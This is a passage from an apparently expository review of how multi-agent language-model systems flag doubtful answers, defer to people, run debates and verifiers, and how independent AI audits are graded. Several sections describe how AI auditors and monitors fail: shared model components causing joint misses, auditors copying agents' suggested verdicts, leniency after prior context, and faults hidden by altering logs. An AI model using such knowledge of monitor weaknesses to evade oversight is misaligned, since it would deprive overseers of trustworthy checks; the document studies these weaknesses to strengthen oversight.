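A different approach is to look up how often the system was right in similar cases. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed such a method with the same three models in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*. Some of them also worked on Conformal Social Choice.

The user declares a budget $\beta$, the largest acceptable share of all questions on which the system acts and is wrong. The system stores past debates with known answers and places each one on a map by its top probability and margin. For a new question, it finds the $k$ nearest past cases and computes a cautious estimate of its own reliability:

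$$B = \hat q - b - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(12/\delta)}{2k}}$$

Here $\hat q$ is the share of those cases in which the leading answer was right, and $b$ allows for differences between the cases. The last term allows for luck in a sample of $k$ cases. The 12 is four rounds times three neighbourhood sizes (128, 256 and 512), and $\delta$ is a 3% allowance for the estimate being too high. The system uses the size that gives the highest $B$.

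The system acts in the first round in which $B$ reaches $1.05 - \beta$. The extra 0.05 covers the 3% allowance and another 2% for relevant information that the top probability and margin leave out. If $B$ never reaches that level, the system defers to a person.

Suppose 98% of the 512 nearest cases were right and $b$ is 0.03. The last term is about 0.08, so $B$ is about 0.87. With a budget of 0.20, $B$ must be at least 0.85 and the system acts, but with a budget of 0.15, $B$ must be at least 0.90 and the system defers.

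Even if all 512 cases were right and $b$ were zero, $B$ would be only 0.92. A budget of 0.10 requires 0.95, so the system can never act at that budget, and in the tests it never did.

With a budget of 0.15 on MMLU-Pro, it acted on 29.8% of the questions and was right on 98.0% of those. It acted wrongly on only 0.6% of all questions, far below the permitted 15%.

The main results use looser budgets, chosen on training data as a multiple of each benchmark's error rate. With a budget of 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, the system acted on 71.1% of the questions and was right on 93.9% of those. But the debate's final answers were wrong on only about 16% of all the questions, so accepting every answer would also have met the budget. The same was true on the other five benchmarks. The guarantee therefore added little at these settings, although the system selected its answers well.

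Tying the budget to the error rate also makes the system least careful where it makes the most mistakes. When the budget followed each subject's error rate, it rose to 0.80 in law. The system acted on 74.3% of law questions and was right on only 73.0% of those. In mathematics, the most accurate subject, the budget was 0.14 and the system never acted. Conformal Social Choice did the reverse. When it could stop early, it settled 98.2% of mathematics questions and 6.2% of law questions. The cost rule would use the same top-probability threshold in both subjects if the costs of errors and checks did not differ between them.

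A plain top-probability threshold did about as well as the act-or-defer method when Wang and colleagues tuned it to act on about as many questions. Across four benchmarks, the accuracy of the accepted answers differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The method is meant to turn a stated budget into a rule before deployment, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that it picks better answers.

The study also tests the margin directly, which few studies do. On MMLU-Pro with a budget of 0.15, the system acted on 30.7% of the questions when it used the top probability alone, and its actions were wrong on 0.7% of all questions. Adding the margin changed these figures to 29.8% and 0.6%. The results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, were just as close. Perhaps most questions had only one or two serious candidates, in which case the margin would add little. The test counted wrong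 actions, so it doesn't show whether the margin helps find answers that a new prompt would change.

The method needs a lot of labelled data. On MMLU-Pro, it acted on 26.8% of the questions when it had 5,319 stored cases, but on only 0.1% when it had 1,329. Conformal prediction can set a threshold at the 5% level with as few as 19 labelled cases, though its coverage then varies widely from one set of 19 to another.

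### When a threshold goes out of date

The cost threshold of 0.9375 depends only on the costs, so a new model doesn't change it. But a new model can change how often answers with a given raw score are right. Suppose answers with a raw score of 0.95 were right 94% of the time before an update and 85% after it. Checking such an answer now saves 12 and costs 5, but a system that still uses the old conversion will usually skip the check. The developer has to refit the curve that converts scores into probabilities. Conformal thresholds, tuned cut-offs and stored past cases also need fresh labelled data for the same reason.

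Changing the questions can matter just as much. If Wang and colleagues had used the mathematics threshold of 0.26 for law, the system would probably have accepted nearly every unanimous answer, and about a third of those were wrong. The threshold also depends on the number of debate rounds. At the 10% level, the mathematics threshold rose from 0.40 before the debate to 0.87 after it.

Wang and colleagues also replaced Qwen-3 32B with Amazon Nova Pro and set new thresholds for five subjects. The new panel flagged 77.4% of its wrong consensuses. But in physics its lists contained the right answer only 90.5% to 92.6% of the time, depending on the round, instead of the intended 95%. That shortfall is larger than the usual variation of one or two points between random splits with the original panel. A developer should therefore test a new threshold on a second set of labelled questions.

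A new prompt can make a threshold fail without any visible error. If it makes the models' probabilities more extreme, more runners-up will fall below $t$ and the system will accept more answers, even if the models are no more accurate. A sudden rise in the share of accepted answers is a useful warning sign that can be detected without labels. But a steady share doesn't prove that the threshold still works, because accuracy could have fallen while the probabilities stayed the same.

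Measuring the change requires recent questions with known answers. With 100 questions, an estimate of 95% coverage has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a fall to 90% could be hard to distinguish from chance. Using 400 questions halves the standard error to about 1.1 points.

A system can also adjust its thresholds continuously. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes one that uses each new piece of feedback to update its rules for escalating to a larger model or a human expert. But if feedback comes only from escalated cases, it will never include errors in the answers the system accepted, so someone has to check a sample of those too.

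## What should be done with a flagged answer?

A flag shows that the leading answer is doubtful, but it doesn't show how to fix it. The system can draw more samples, ask another model, run a debate, check the reasoning, ask a person or decline to answer. The best choice depends largely on whether the right answer is probably among the candidates.

### Matching the response to the flag

In the belief state (0.48, 0.43, 0.09), the top two candidates hold 91% of the probability, so one of them is probably right. The system needs a test that can distinguish between them, such as running a program or finding a clause in a contract.

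In the diffuse state from earlier, with one candidate at 0.30 and seven at 0.10, any two candidates have at least a 60% chance of both being wrong, so choosing between them would probably give a wrong answer. The system should first look for new candidates or new evidence, or clarify the question. For example, if five models give five different figures for a company's revenue, they may have assumed different years.

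This matching is based on reasoning. None of the studies below assigned responses by type of flag and compared the results, but some of their data are consistent with it.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had small open models answer each mathematics question four times. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench, which is based on an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half were altered versions of the originals. The last column is calculated from their figures.

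| Questions | Majority wrong | Share of those errors with the right answer among the four |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11.5% | 53% |
| MATH-500 | 43.6% | 28% |
| JEEBench | 76.0% | 24% |

On the two harder sets, even a perfect choice among the candidates would have fixed only about a quarter of the errors.

The vote split gives some indication of whether the right answer is among the candidates. On the GSM8K questions used for development, candidates with two of the four votes were right 51.1% of the time, and candidates with one vote were right 9.7% of the time. If those averages held for every split, a 2–2 tie would nearly always include the right answer, but a four-way split would miss it about 61% of the time. Both splits have a margin of zero, so only the top probability distinguishes them, at 0.50 for the tie and 0.25 for the four-way split.

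Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give a formula for how much any response gains over a majority vote:

$$\text{gain} = H R + N I - V D$$

$H$ is the share of questions where the vote is wrong but at least one model proposed the right answer, and $R$ is the fraction of those that the response corrects. $N$ is the share where no model proposed the right answer, and $I$ is the fraction of those that the response corrects. $V$ is the share where the vote is right, and $D$ is the fraction of those that the response makes wrong. A response that only chooses among existing candidates has an $I$ of zero.

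### More samples or another model?

Drawing more samples from the same model helps mainly when the flag was based on only a few samples. In Agrawal and colleagues' data, adding a fourth sample to three raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points.

A different model may be able to answer a question that the first one can't. *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ModelSwitch, a method that changes models when one model's samples disagree. It divides a fixed number of samples equally among the models and samples the strongest first. If all of a model's samples agree, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it moves on to the next model. If no earlier model's samples all agree, it combines the samples from every model in a weighted vote.

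The vote gives more weight to models whose own samples agree. Suppose one model answers A three times and B twice, another answers B three times and A twice, and a third answers C five times. Each answer has five votes, but C wins if the models have similar track records. The weighting therefore favours a model that repeats the same answer, even when that answer is wrong.

With two models and a plain vote, stopping early does not reduce accuracy. If all eight of the first model's samples are A, the second model's eight can at most produce a tie, which the method settles in favour of A.

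Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with up to 16 samples per question. On average, the system used 34% fewer samples than the limit. It used 9.2 per question on GSM8K and 13.4 on MMLU-Pro, so it called the second model on about 15% and 68% of the questions, respectively. On MathBench, another set of mathematics questions, it scored 79.7%, compared with 75.3% for 16 samples from Gemini alone and 72.7% for 16 from GPT-4o mini.

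Adding a third model, Claude 3 Haiku, gave 63.2% on MMLU-Pro with up to 15 samples. Six debate and collaboration systems, also limited to 15 samples, scored 44.0% to 52.6%, which is lower than the 53% from a single sample of the best model.

These models are now old, but the method is easy to apply to a flagged answer. The system should recompute both flags after adding the second model's answers. ModelSwitch never switches when the first model is unanimous, so it doesn't correct errors that the first model repeats in every answer.

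### When is a debate worth running?

Debate can make right answers wrong as well as correct wrong ones. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) describes a system meant to predict when a debate will help. One model writes an answer and a case for an alternative, and gives a confidence score for each. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words and sentence complexity. A small neural network combines these features with the confidence scores into a single score, and the system starts a debate if that score is below 0.7. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets that they did not use for testing.

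The table compares debating every question with iMAD's choices, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. All figures are shares of all the questions.

| Questions | Always debate: fixed | Always debate: spoiled | iMAD: debated | iMAD: fixed | iMAD: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1% | 14.0% | 21.9% | 16.2% | 2.7% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 11.9% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 4.2% | 7.5% | 3.4% | 1.1% |

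On GSM8K, iMAD kept most of the benefit of debate and avoided most of the harm. Its accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 71.3% for a single answer and 76.4% for debating every question. It used 1,025 tokens per question, while a single answer used 618 and debating every question used 3,446. On MMLU, the network missed about half of the useful debates, and debating every question was slightly more accurate.

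The GSM8K gain may not carry over to other setups. The starting score of 71.3% is low for this model on grade-school arithmetic, and the 512-token output limit may have cut some solutions short.

A simpler rule, which started a debate when the model's confidence was below 0.8, reached only 72.6% on GSM8K because many wrong answers came with high confidence. That rule used one model's confidence in one answer, so the result doesn't show how well a flag based on several models would work for selecting questions to debate. If a system debates a flagged question, it should keep the flags from before the debate.

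### Comparing two solutions where they part

Two solutions that reach different answers often share their first few steps, so the system can save work by checking only the first step where they differ.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with AgentAuditor, a method described in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. It breaks each solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree whose branches mark disagreements. At each fork, an auditing model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks a branch. If the model's confidence is low, the system keeps several branches open and compares the full solutions at the end.

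The auditor also sees how many models support each branch, which could bias it towards the majority. Yang and colleagues counter this by training the auditor on cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right.

In tests with small Llama and Qwen models in five multi-agent systems, AgentAuditor beat majority voting by 0.7 to 5.7 points on every combination of system and benchmark. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it chose the minority's answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% on AMC, a set of competition problems. A judge that read the complete solutions chose it 73% of the time on AMC. The paper's text and table give different GSM8K scores for the judge. AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the judge.

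The audit also overturned 2.7% of the right majorities on GSM8K and 8.3% on AMC. At those rates, it improves accuracy if the minority is right at least once for every 24 times the majority is right on GSM8K, or once for every 10 times on AMC. Answers with a narrow margin should meet that condition more easily than answers with a wide one, so the margin flag is a natural way to choose which answers to audit. The audit can't find a mistake in a step that all the solutions share, because it checks only the steps where they differ.

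### Asking a stronger model to check

Agrawal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a model about ten times the size of the largest solver, as a checker. When a solver's four answers disagreed, the checker read one solution for each distinct answer, without seeing the vote counts. In one version, it filled in a form for each solution, quoting the facts used and marking whether each condition held. In the other, it reasoned freely and could reject every candidate.

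| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of four | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Solver checks its own answers (form) | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Stronger checker (form) | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Stronger checker (free reasoning) | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Right answer among the four | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

Results got worse when the solvers checked their own answers with the form, but improved when the stronger model used it. Free reasoning was more accurate than the form on every set and added fewer tokens, from 21% of the number used in the original sampling on GSM8K to 69% on JEEBench.

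Zhao and colleagues' formula splits the 9.6-point net gain on MATH-500 into a gain and a loss. $H$ was 12.4%, and the free-reasoning checker fixed 82% of those questions, which added 10.1 points. It also turned 0.9% of the correct majority answers into wrong ones, which subtracted 0.5 points.

Agrawal and colleagues also calculated how reliable a checker must be before it should overrule a vote. On their GSM8K development questions, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time (odds of 3.5 to 1), while an answer with one vote had odds of about 1 to 9. A checker should therefore overturn a 3–1 vote only if a favourable verdict on the minority answer is at least 32 times as likely when that answer is right as when it is wrong. For a 2–1–1 split, the ratio must be at least 9.7, and for a 2–2 tie, any ratio above 1 is enough.

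The solvers' verdicts on their own work had a ratio of only 1.6 on GSM8K. That could help break a tie, but the system also let these verdicts overturn clear majorities. The stronger checker's ratio was 47.5. Doubt from a narrow margin is therefore the easiest to resolve, because even a modest check can decide between the leading answers, while overturning a wide margin takes much stronger evidence.

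A checker that can reject every candidate can also detect when the right answer is missing. On JEEBench, the free-reasoning checker named no winner in 68.4% of the cases where the solver's answers disagreed, and the right answer was among the candidates in only 6.1% of those no-winner cases. When it did name a winner, it was right 98.1% of the time. When the checker rejects every candidate, there is good reason to stop comparing them and look for new ones.

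These results probably overstate the checker's performance somewhat, since Agrawal and colleagues kept an altered question only if the same model could solve it. But the free-reasoning version still gained 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 points on the unaltered questions. The researchers did not test how well the checker would do by answering the questions itself. If it did better that way, the solvers' candidates would be unnecessary.

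A weaker model can sometimes help check a stronger model's answers by demanding explanations. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defends an answer as a short list of claims, and a second model challenges the weakest claim, then accepts or rejects the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended answers to the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged them. Answers that Haiku accepted without any change were right 84.2% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the rest.

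On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, the result reversed. Accepted answers were right 15.2% of the time and the rest 22.3%. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted the ones it couldn't assess. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, separated right answers from wrong ones much better on the same exam. Accepted answers were right 59.0% of the time and the rest 31.0%.

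On GPQA, Sedoc and colleagues also separately drew eight samples per question from Sonnet. When all eight agreed, the answers that Sonnet defended were right 96% of the time if Haiku accepted them and 63% if it did not. When the samples disagreed, which is when a vote-share rule might flag the answer, the defended answers were right 59% of the time whether or not Haiku accepted them. The comparison covers only 56 questions, but this kind of challenge may be more useful for finding errors among unflagged answers than for identifying correct answers among flagged ones.

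### Checking a proof step by step

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tests a stricter check called Theoria. One model rewrites the solution as a series of small steps, each supported by a calculation, a citation or a fact from the question. Other models judge the steps. The system tries to repair any steps that fail, then either certifies the answer or declines to.

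With small open models on 100 GPQA questions, it certified 35% of the attempts. Certified answers were right 87.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the models' first answers. On 30 AIME problems, tried three times each, it certified 19 of the 90 attempts, and 18 of those 19 were right.

The proof check used about 116,000 tokens per question, mostly input tokens, which is about as many as 19 ordinary attempts use. It used about as many output tokens as eight attempts, and keeping the 35 questions with the most agreement among eight attempts gave 82.9% accuracy. The proof check's accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the uncertainty range for that difference was −8.2 to 18.5, so the study can't show that the proof check was better. Voting with 30 attempts used about 1.6 times as many total tokens as the proof check, kept 41% of the questions, and got 92.7% of them right.

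The system usually declined an answer because of its own software faults, not because a judge rejected the answer. In a diagnostic run of 100 problems, 12 attempts crashed and 60 ended because the system failed to write a valid proof. In 52 of those 60, no proof reached a judge. A system should therefore log crashes, failures to write a proof and real rejections separately, so that it doesn't treat its own faults as evidence against an answer.

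A certified answer can still have unsound reasoning. An outside AI auditor accepted only 61% to 68% of the certified GPQA proofs, depending on how Gupta and colleagues counted its verdicts. Some certificates relied on an assumption that the system had added, and those answers were right 78.4% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the others. Reviewers should check a certified answer's added assumptions first.

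### Handing over or declining to answer

A human reviewer can bring evidence the models never had, but has limited time. The reviewer should receive the remaining candidates, the evidence for each, and the tests the system has already tried. If the probability is spread across many answers, the reviewer should also see the original question without a shortlist, since the right answer may not be on it. It seems sensible to hide the vote counts until the reviewer has formed a view. Agrawal and colleagues did this with their checker but did not test it with people.

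If nobody is available to review a flagged answer, the system can withhold it, using Chow's rule to set the cut-off. For example, if a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100 and a withheld answer as a loss of 30, the system should answer only if the top probability is at least 0.70.

### A system that decides where to dig

*Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines most of these ideas to look for leaks in city water pipes, where a wrong answer sends a crew to dig up the wrong street. The system uses similar flags, but its candidates come from a physical simulation instead of language models' votes.

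When pressure sensors report something unusual, the system considers a leak in each of 15 to 25 zones, a surge in demand, a faulty sensor, a wrongly set valve, or nothing that needs action. This last option is not the null state described earlier, which would mean that every listed explanation is wrong. The system simulates each explanation and compares the predicted pressures with the readings. Its score for explanation $h$ is

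$$\log P(h) = \log P_0(h) - \frac{\lVert r_h \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{k_h}{2}\log m + \text{constant}$$

$P_0(h)$ is the probability of explanation $h$ before the readings, $r_h$ is the list of gaps between predicted and actual pressures, $\sigma$ is the sensors' typical error and $m$ is the number of sensors. The third term penalises an explanation for each of its $k_h$ adjustable parts, because extra parts make it easier to fit noise. A leak has two, its place and its size, and a demand surge has one. With 30 sensors, the penalty divides a leak's score by 30 and a surge's by about 5.5. Adding the penalty reduced the number of demand surges the system mistook for leaks from nine in 100 to one.

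The system then calculates three numbers: the total probability of a leak in any zone, the margin between the top two explanations, and the entropy. It recommends digging only if the case passes six checks:

1. The top explanation is a leak, and the total leak probability is at least 0.5.
2. The suspected area is small enough to search.
3. The margin is at least 0.12.
4. The runner-up has a probability of at most 0.20.
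5. The simulated leak fits the readings.
6. The recommended action is safe.

These are the thresholds for the main test. The system reports entropy, but none of the six checks uses it.

The total leak probability can be high even when the location is very uncertain. In one case the total was 0.98, but the margin between the top two explanations was only 0.02. Under a rule based on the total alone, a crew would have gone to the wrong zone. The margin check prevented this.

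None of the checks sets a minimum probability for the leading zone. If the diffuse state from earlier described eight possible leak zones, the total would be 1.0, the margin 0.20 and the runner-up 0.10. It would pass all three probability checks despite a 70% chance that the leading zone is the wrong place to dig. A top-probability flag on the zone would catch this.

When two zones are nearly tied, the system requests pressure readings at the three unmonitored points where the competing explanations' predictions differ most. Among these studies, this comes closest to testing a response matched to the flag. On a set of simulated leaks that included very small ones, the extra readings raised the share placed in the right zone from 70.5% to 74.5%, compared with 71.3% for readings at three random points. On a set without the smallest leaks, the chosen readings made no difference on average.

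| Test | Cases | Acted on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXA7, a simulated network | 550 | 223 | 214 |
| L-Town, a public benchmark | 33 | 4 | 4 |
| City D, dig | 194 | 5 | 3 |
| City D, survey a district | 194 | 85 | 85 |

On EXA7, the same system named the right zone for 82% of the leaks when it had to answer every time, and 96% of its recommendations were right when it could abstain. A rule based only on total leak probability scored 93% with the same number of actions. In a separate comparison, a single confidence threshold fitted to labelled cases scored 99.4%, against 97.9% for the six checks. The checks' main advantage is that they need no labelled cases and give a reason for each refusal.

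The L-Town result is encouraging but is based on four cases. The rule based on total leak probability got three of its four right, so the margin check's advantage there comes from a single leak. The margin check also blocked one recommendation that would have been right.

City D is an example of what to do when the available evidence can't settle the question. Mu and colleagues simulated the pressures for leaks at the locations of 194 real repairs. Most of the leaks were so small that even with a pressure sensor at every junction, only five would have stood out from the noise of a single reading, so more pressure data of the same kind would have helped little. The system instead used the flow of water into each district, which rises by exactly the amount that leaks out. The flow readings were too coarse to choose a place to dig, but they identified the right district for 85 of the leaks,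 and a crew could then search that district with listening equipment. These readings were also simulated, so the real meters may do worse.

If a case fails the checks and further readings don't help, the system gives a person the surviving explanations and the reason each check failed. A language model also reviews cases that pass. It can block a dig but can't approve one that failed a check. It caught all 16 reports that Mu and colleagues had deliberately corrupted in ways its instructions described. Of 64 reports with other contradictions, such as probabilities adding up to more than one, it caught at most two. After the researchers added a sentence asking it to look for any other inconsistency, it caught 49.

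### One flagged case from start to finish

Suppose a company asks several models when a contract expires. The belief state is 0.48 for 2027, 0.43 for 2028 and 0.09 for 2026. Both flags apply because the top probability of 0.48 is below the illustrative threshold of 0.5, and the margin of 0.05 is below the illustrative threshold of 0.15. The procedure below uses invented numbers and the earlier example costs of 100 for a wrong answer and 5 for a check that corrects 80% of errors.

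1. Save the question, the raw answers, the belief state, the model versions and the flags before any model sees another's answer.
2. Look for a clerical cause, such as a failed reply or two wordings of one answer that the system counted separately. Here there is none.
3. Add the top two probabilities. They come to 0.91, so this is a close contest. If the total were low, the next step would be to clarify the question or look for new candidates.
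4. Set a limit on the number of checks, here two, and write down what each possible result would mean. Repeating a check until it gives a welcome result would make the evidence look stronger than it is.
5. Choose the check that best separates the leaders. The models disagree about whether the parties extended the contract, so the system searches the company's files for a signed amendment. This check should save about 42 and costs 5.
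6. Update the probabilities. The search finds an amendment that extends the contract to 2028. Suppose past cases suggest that such a document is 30 times as likely to turn up if 2028 is right as if either other year is. Multiplying 0.43 by 30 and rescaling gives 0.96 for 2028, 0.04 for 2027 and less than 0.01 for 2026.
7. Stop when another check would cost more than it saves. A second check would now save about 3 and cost 5, so the system returns 2028.
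8. If the search had found nothing useful and the second check had also failed, give the case to a person with the candidates, the evidence and both results. If nobody is available, answer only if the top probability is high enough to justify the risk of an error.
9. Record the checks, their cost, the final probabilities and how the case ended: an answer, a handover, a refusal or a software failure. Add the correct answer if it later becomes known, so that the developer can see which checks were worth running.

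## What makes an audit independent, and which answers should it cover?

An *independent audit* is a fresh judgment by a party that doesn't share the original models' information, errors or incentives. The checks in the previous section each try to settle one doubtful answer, but an audit can also test a whole system. Ideally the auditor uses a different underlying model and different evidence, hasn't seen the earlier verdicts, and gains nothing by agreeing with them.

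An audit that misses the same errors as the system it checks adds work but almost no protection. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and an auditor reviews them all. If the auditor catches only 10 of the errors, 90 remain among the 990 approved answers, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%. Someone who assumed the audit catches 90% of errors would estimate 1.1%.

With the costs from the earlier examples, an auditor that corrects 10% of errors is worth using only on answers with a top probability below 0.5, compared with 0.9375 for one that corrects 80%.

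### A different model and different evidence

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether AI reviewers could find 150 errors planted in 30 code modules, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. That wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The records of Claude's reviews lacked the raw output, so Song could not fully verify them.

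Similarity between models seems to matter. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), 12 models from four families checked one another's solutions. The more a checker's solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more likely the checker was to accept a wrong answer.

Using a different model helps much less if both models rely on the same faulty document. Independence also depends on whether the auditor consults anything beyond the original reasoning. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), an auditor judged only whether a model's steps supported its conclusion, without knowing the right answer. Llama 3.3 70B got 96.2% of a set of arithmetic problems right, but only 90.2% when the question came with a confident, wrong hint. After the auditor's feedback, it got 96.6% right. This kind of audit can recover an answer that a model worked out and then abandoned, but because it adds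 no new evidence, it would probably approve sound reasoning based on a false document.

### Grading independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales instead of calling it independent or not. They designed the scales for AI agents, which use software tools and act with little supervision.

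| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two systems share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | Model, prompts, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider could rewrite |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited party pays | At most a cloud provider | Signed records with an outside witness |
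| 3 | A regulator or other third party, which also pays | No trained components | Records from hardware that proves which code ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 if it uses the audited system's model and relies on that system's own account. If a company won't disclose which components it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

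A simple model of joint misses supports the second scale. Suppose a shared component makes both the system and its auditor miss an error with probability $\gamma$. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability $q$. Then

$$p = \gamma + (1-\gamma)q, \qquad P(\text{both miss}) = \gamma + (1-\gamma)q^2$$

where $p$ is the miss rate of each one alone. Ghanem and Al-Bander set $p$ at 10% and assume that, with the same model on both sides, 90% of misses have a shared cause. This makes $\gamma$ 9% and $q$ about 1.1%, so both miss an error 9.01% of the time. The auditor therefore catches only 9.9% of the errors that the system missed. Adding more auditors with the same model could raise this to 10% at most, because they all miss the errors with a shared cause.

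Under their other assumptions, an auditor from a different model family catches 50.9% of the missed errors, and one with the top grade for shared components catches 85.9%. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches. An internal audit that uses the same model and ordinary logs then reports 5.9% of the faults that leave a trace in the logs, and none of the faults that someone has hidden by altering the logs. Hiring an outside firm that uses the same model raises the 5.9% only to 8.9%, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with top grades for components and evidence reports at least 51.6% of each type of fault in the study.

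Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that these numbers follow from values they chose and do not measure how often audits fail in practice. When they vary the two main assumptions, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The lowest-grade rule is also crude. It gives that internal team an overall grade of 1, even though the team does better in the model than an audit graded 2 on every scale, so readers should see all three grades.

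Even a tamper-proof record can be incomplete. If a program stops reading a file at a size limit and signs the part it has read, the signature is valid but the rest of the file is missing from the record. Under the protocol, auditors should therefore state what each record covers.

### What happens when the auditor sees an earlier verdict?

None of the three scales measures whether the auditor has seen what others concluded. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested this with a simulated supply chain of six AI agents. Arslan planted a defect in the paperwork at one of the first five steps. Each agent filed a report that could name the step where it thought the defect began. A separate model, Qwen3-30B, then read the reports and named one step as the origin.

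In 95% of cases, the auditor chose a step that an agent had already suggested. When GPT-4.1 mini played the agents, none of them suggested the right step in 59.5% of cases. The auditor was right in only 4.1% of those cases, compared with 20% for guessing among the five steps. When given the original paperwork instead of the reports, it was right 60.3% of the time.

Arslan then deleted the clause naming the suspected step from every report and left everything else unchanged.

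| Agents | Right step among their suggestions? | Auditor right with the clause | Auditor right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Hiding the suggestions made the auditor more accurate when they were wrong and less accurate when they were right. By these figures, hiding them improves overall accuracy if more than about a quarter are wrong. For Haiku, 27% were wrong, which is close to that threshold, and the auditor's overall accuracy barely changed.

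The auditor mostly passed on concerns it had read and rarely raised its own. In a separate test, it accused nobody in 7,996 cases with no defect where every agent stayed silent. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6% with Haiku agents.

Stronger auditors had the same problem. When the GPT-4.1 mini agents were wrong, deleting the clause raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. In a simulated software project, the gains were 48 and 61 percentage points, with no clear loss when the suggestions were right. Both settings are artificial. The deletion test followed up on an experiment that found no support for its main hypothesis, about shared responsibility, but Arslan fixed the protocols for these later tests in advance.

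A reviewer can still use the earlier verdicts after reaching a first judgment. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a clinician first decided alone whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. The clinician and a panel of judges disagreed in 15 of 32 cases. For those 15, the clinician then read the panel's reasons and could revise the decision, keep it or call the case ambiguous. The clinician kept the original decision in only one case. The panel may often have been right, but only the first, blind decisions can show how often the two agree independently. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls a judgment made without seeing the machine's verdict a "measurement" and one made with the verdict on screen an "endorsement".

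Hospitals have a similar problem when two nurses check a drug before giving it to a patient. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that some second checks are independent while others are "primed" by the first, so a completed form doesn't show which kind took place. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors more than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies did not establish whether the second check was independent.

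### Does earlier work make an AI auditor lenient?

An auditor's previous work, even on a different question, can affect its judgment. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three open models to check 465 mathematics solutions that people had verified as correct, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. In some runs, the conversation already contained the model's completed audit and repair of another solution.

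The earlier exchange lowered the false-alarm rate in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an equally long exchange about something else. The models mainly became more reluctant to report errors, including real ones, and didn't become detectably better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

In this test, the change did more good than harm. Mazaheri and Mazaheri inspected 50 false alarms from one model and found that 82% were plainly mistaken. But the balance depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Compared with no earlier exchange, the share of correct solutions that one of the Qwen models wrongly flagged was 3.5 percentage points lower, and the share of wrong solutions it caught was 1.6 points lower. With 900 correct and 100 wrong solutions, that means about 32 fewer false alarms and 1.6 more missed errors. If a missed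 error is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the two effects roughly cancel out.

The study covered one type of task and no leading commercial models. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also excluded two Gemma models because changes in framing didn't affect their false-alarm rates, and one of them became slightly stricter after the earlier exchange. Starting each audit in a new conversation is still an easy precaution, but the benefit may be small, since Song found no significant difference when Claude reviewed its work in a new conversation instead of the original one.

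### Rewarding auditors for agreement

X's Community Notes system has rewarded reviewers for matching the consensus. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which notes to display. In September 2022, X began scoring raters on whether their ratings matched the final result, and new users had to reach a minimum score before they could write notes.

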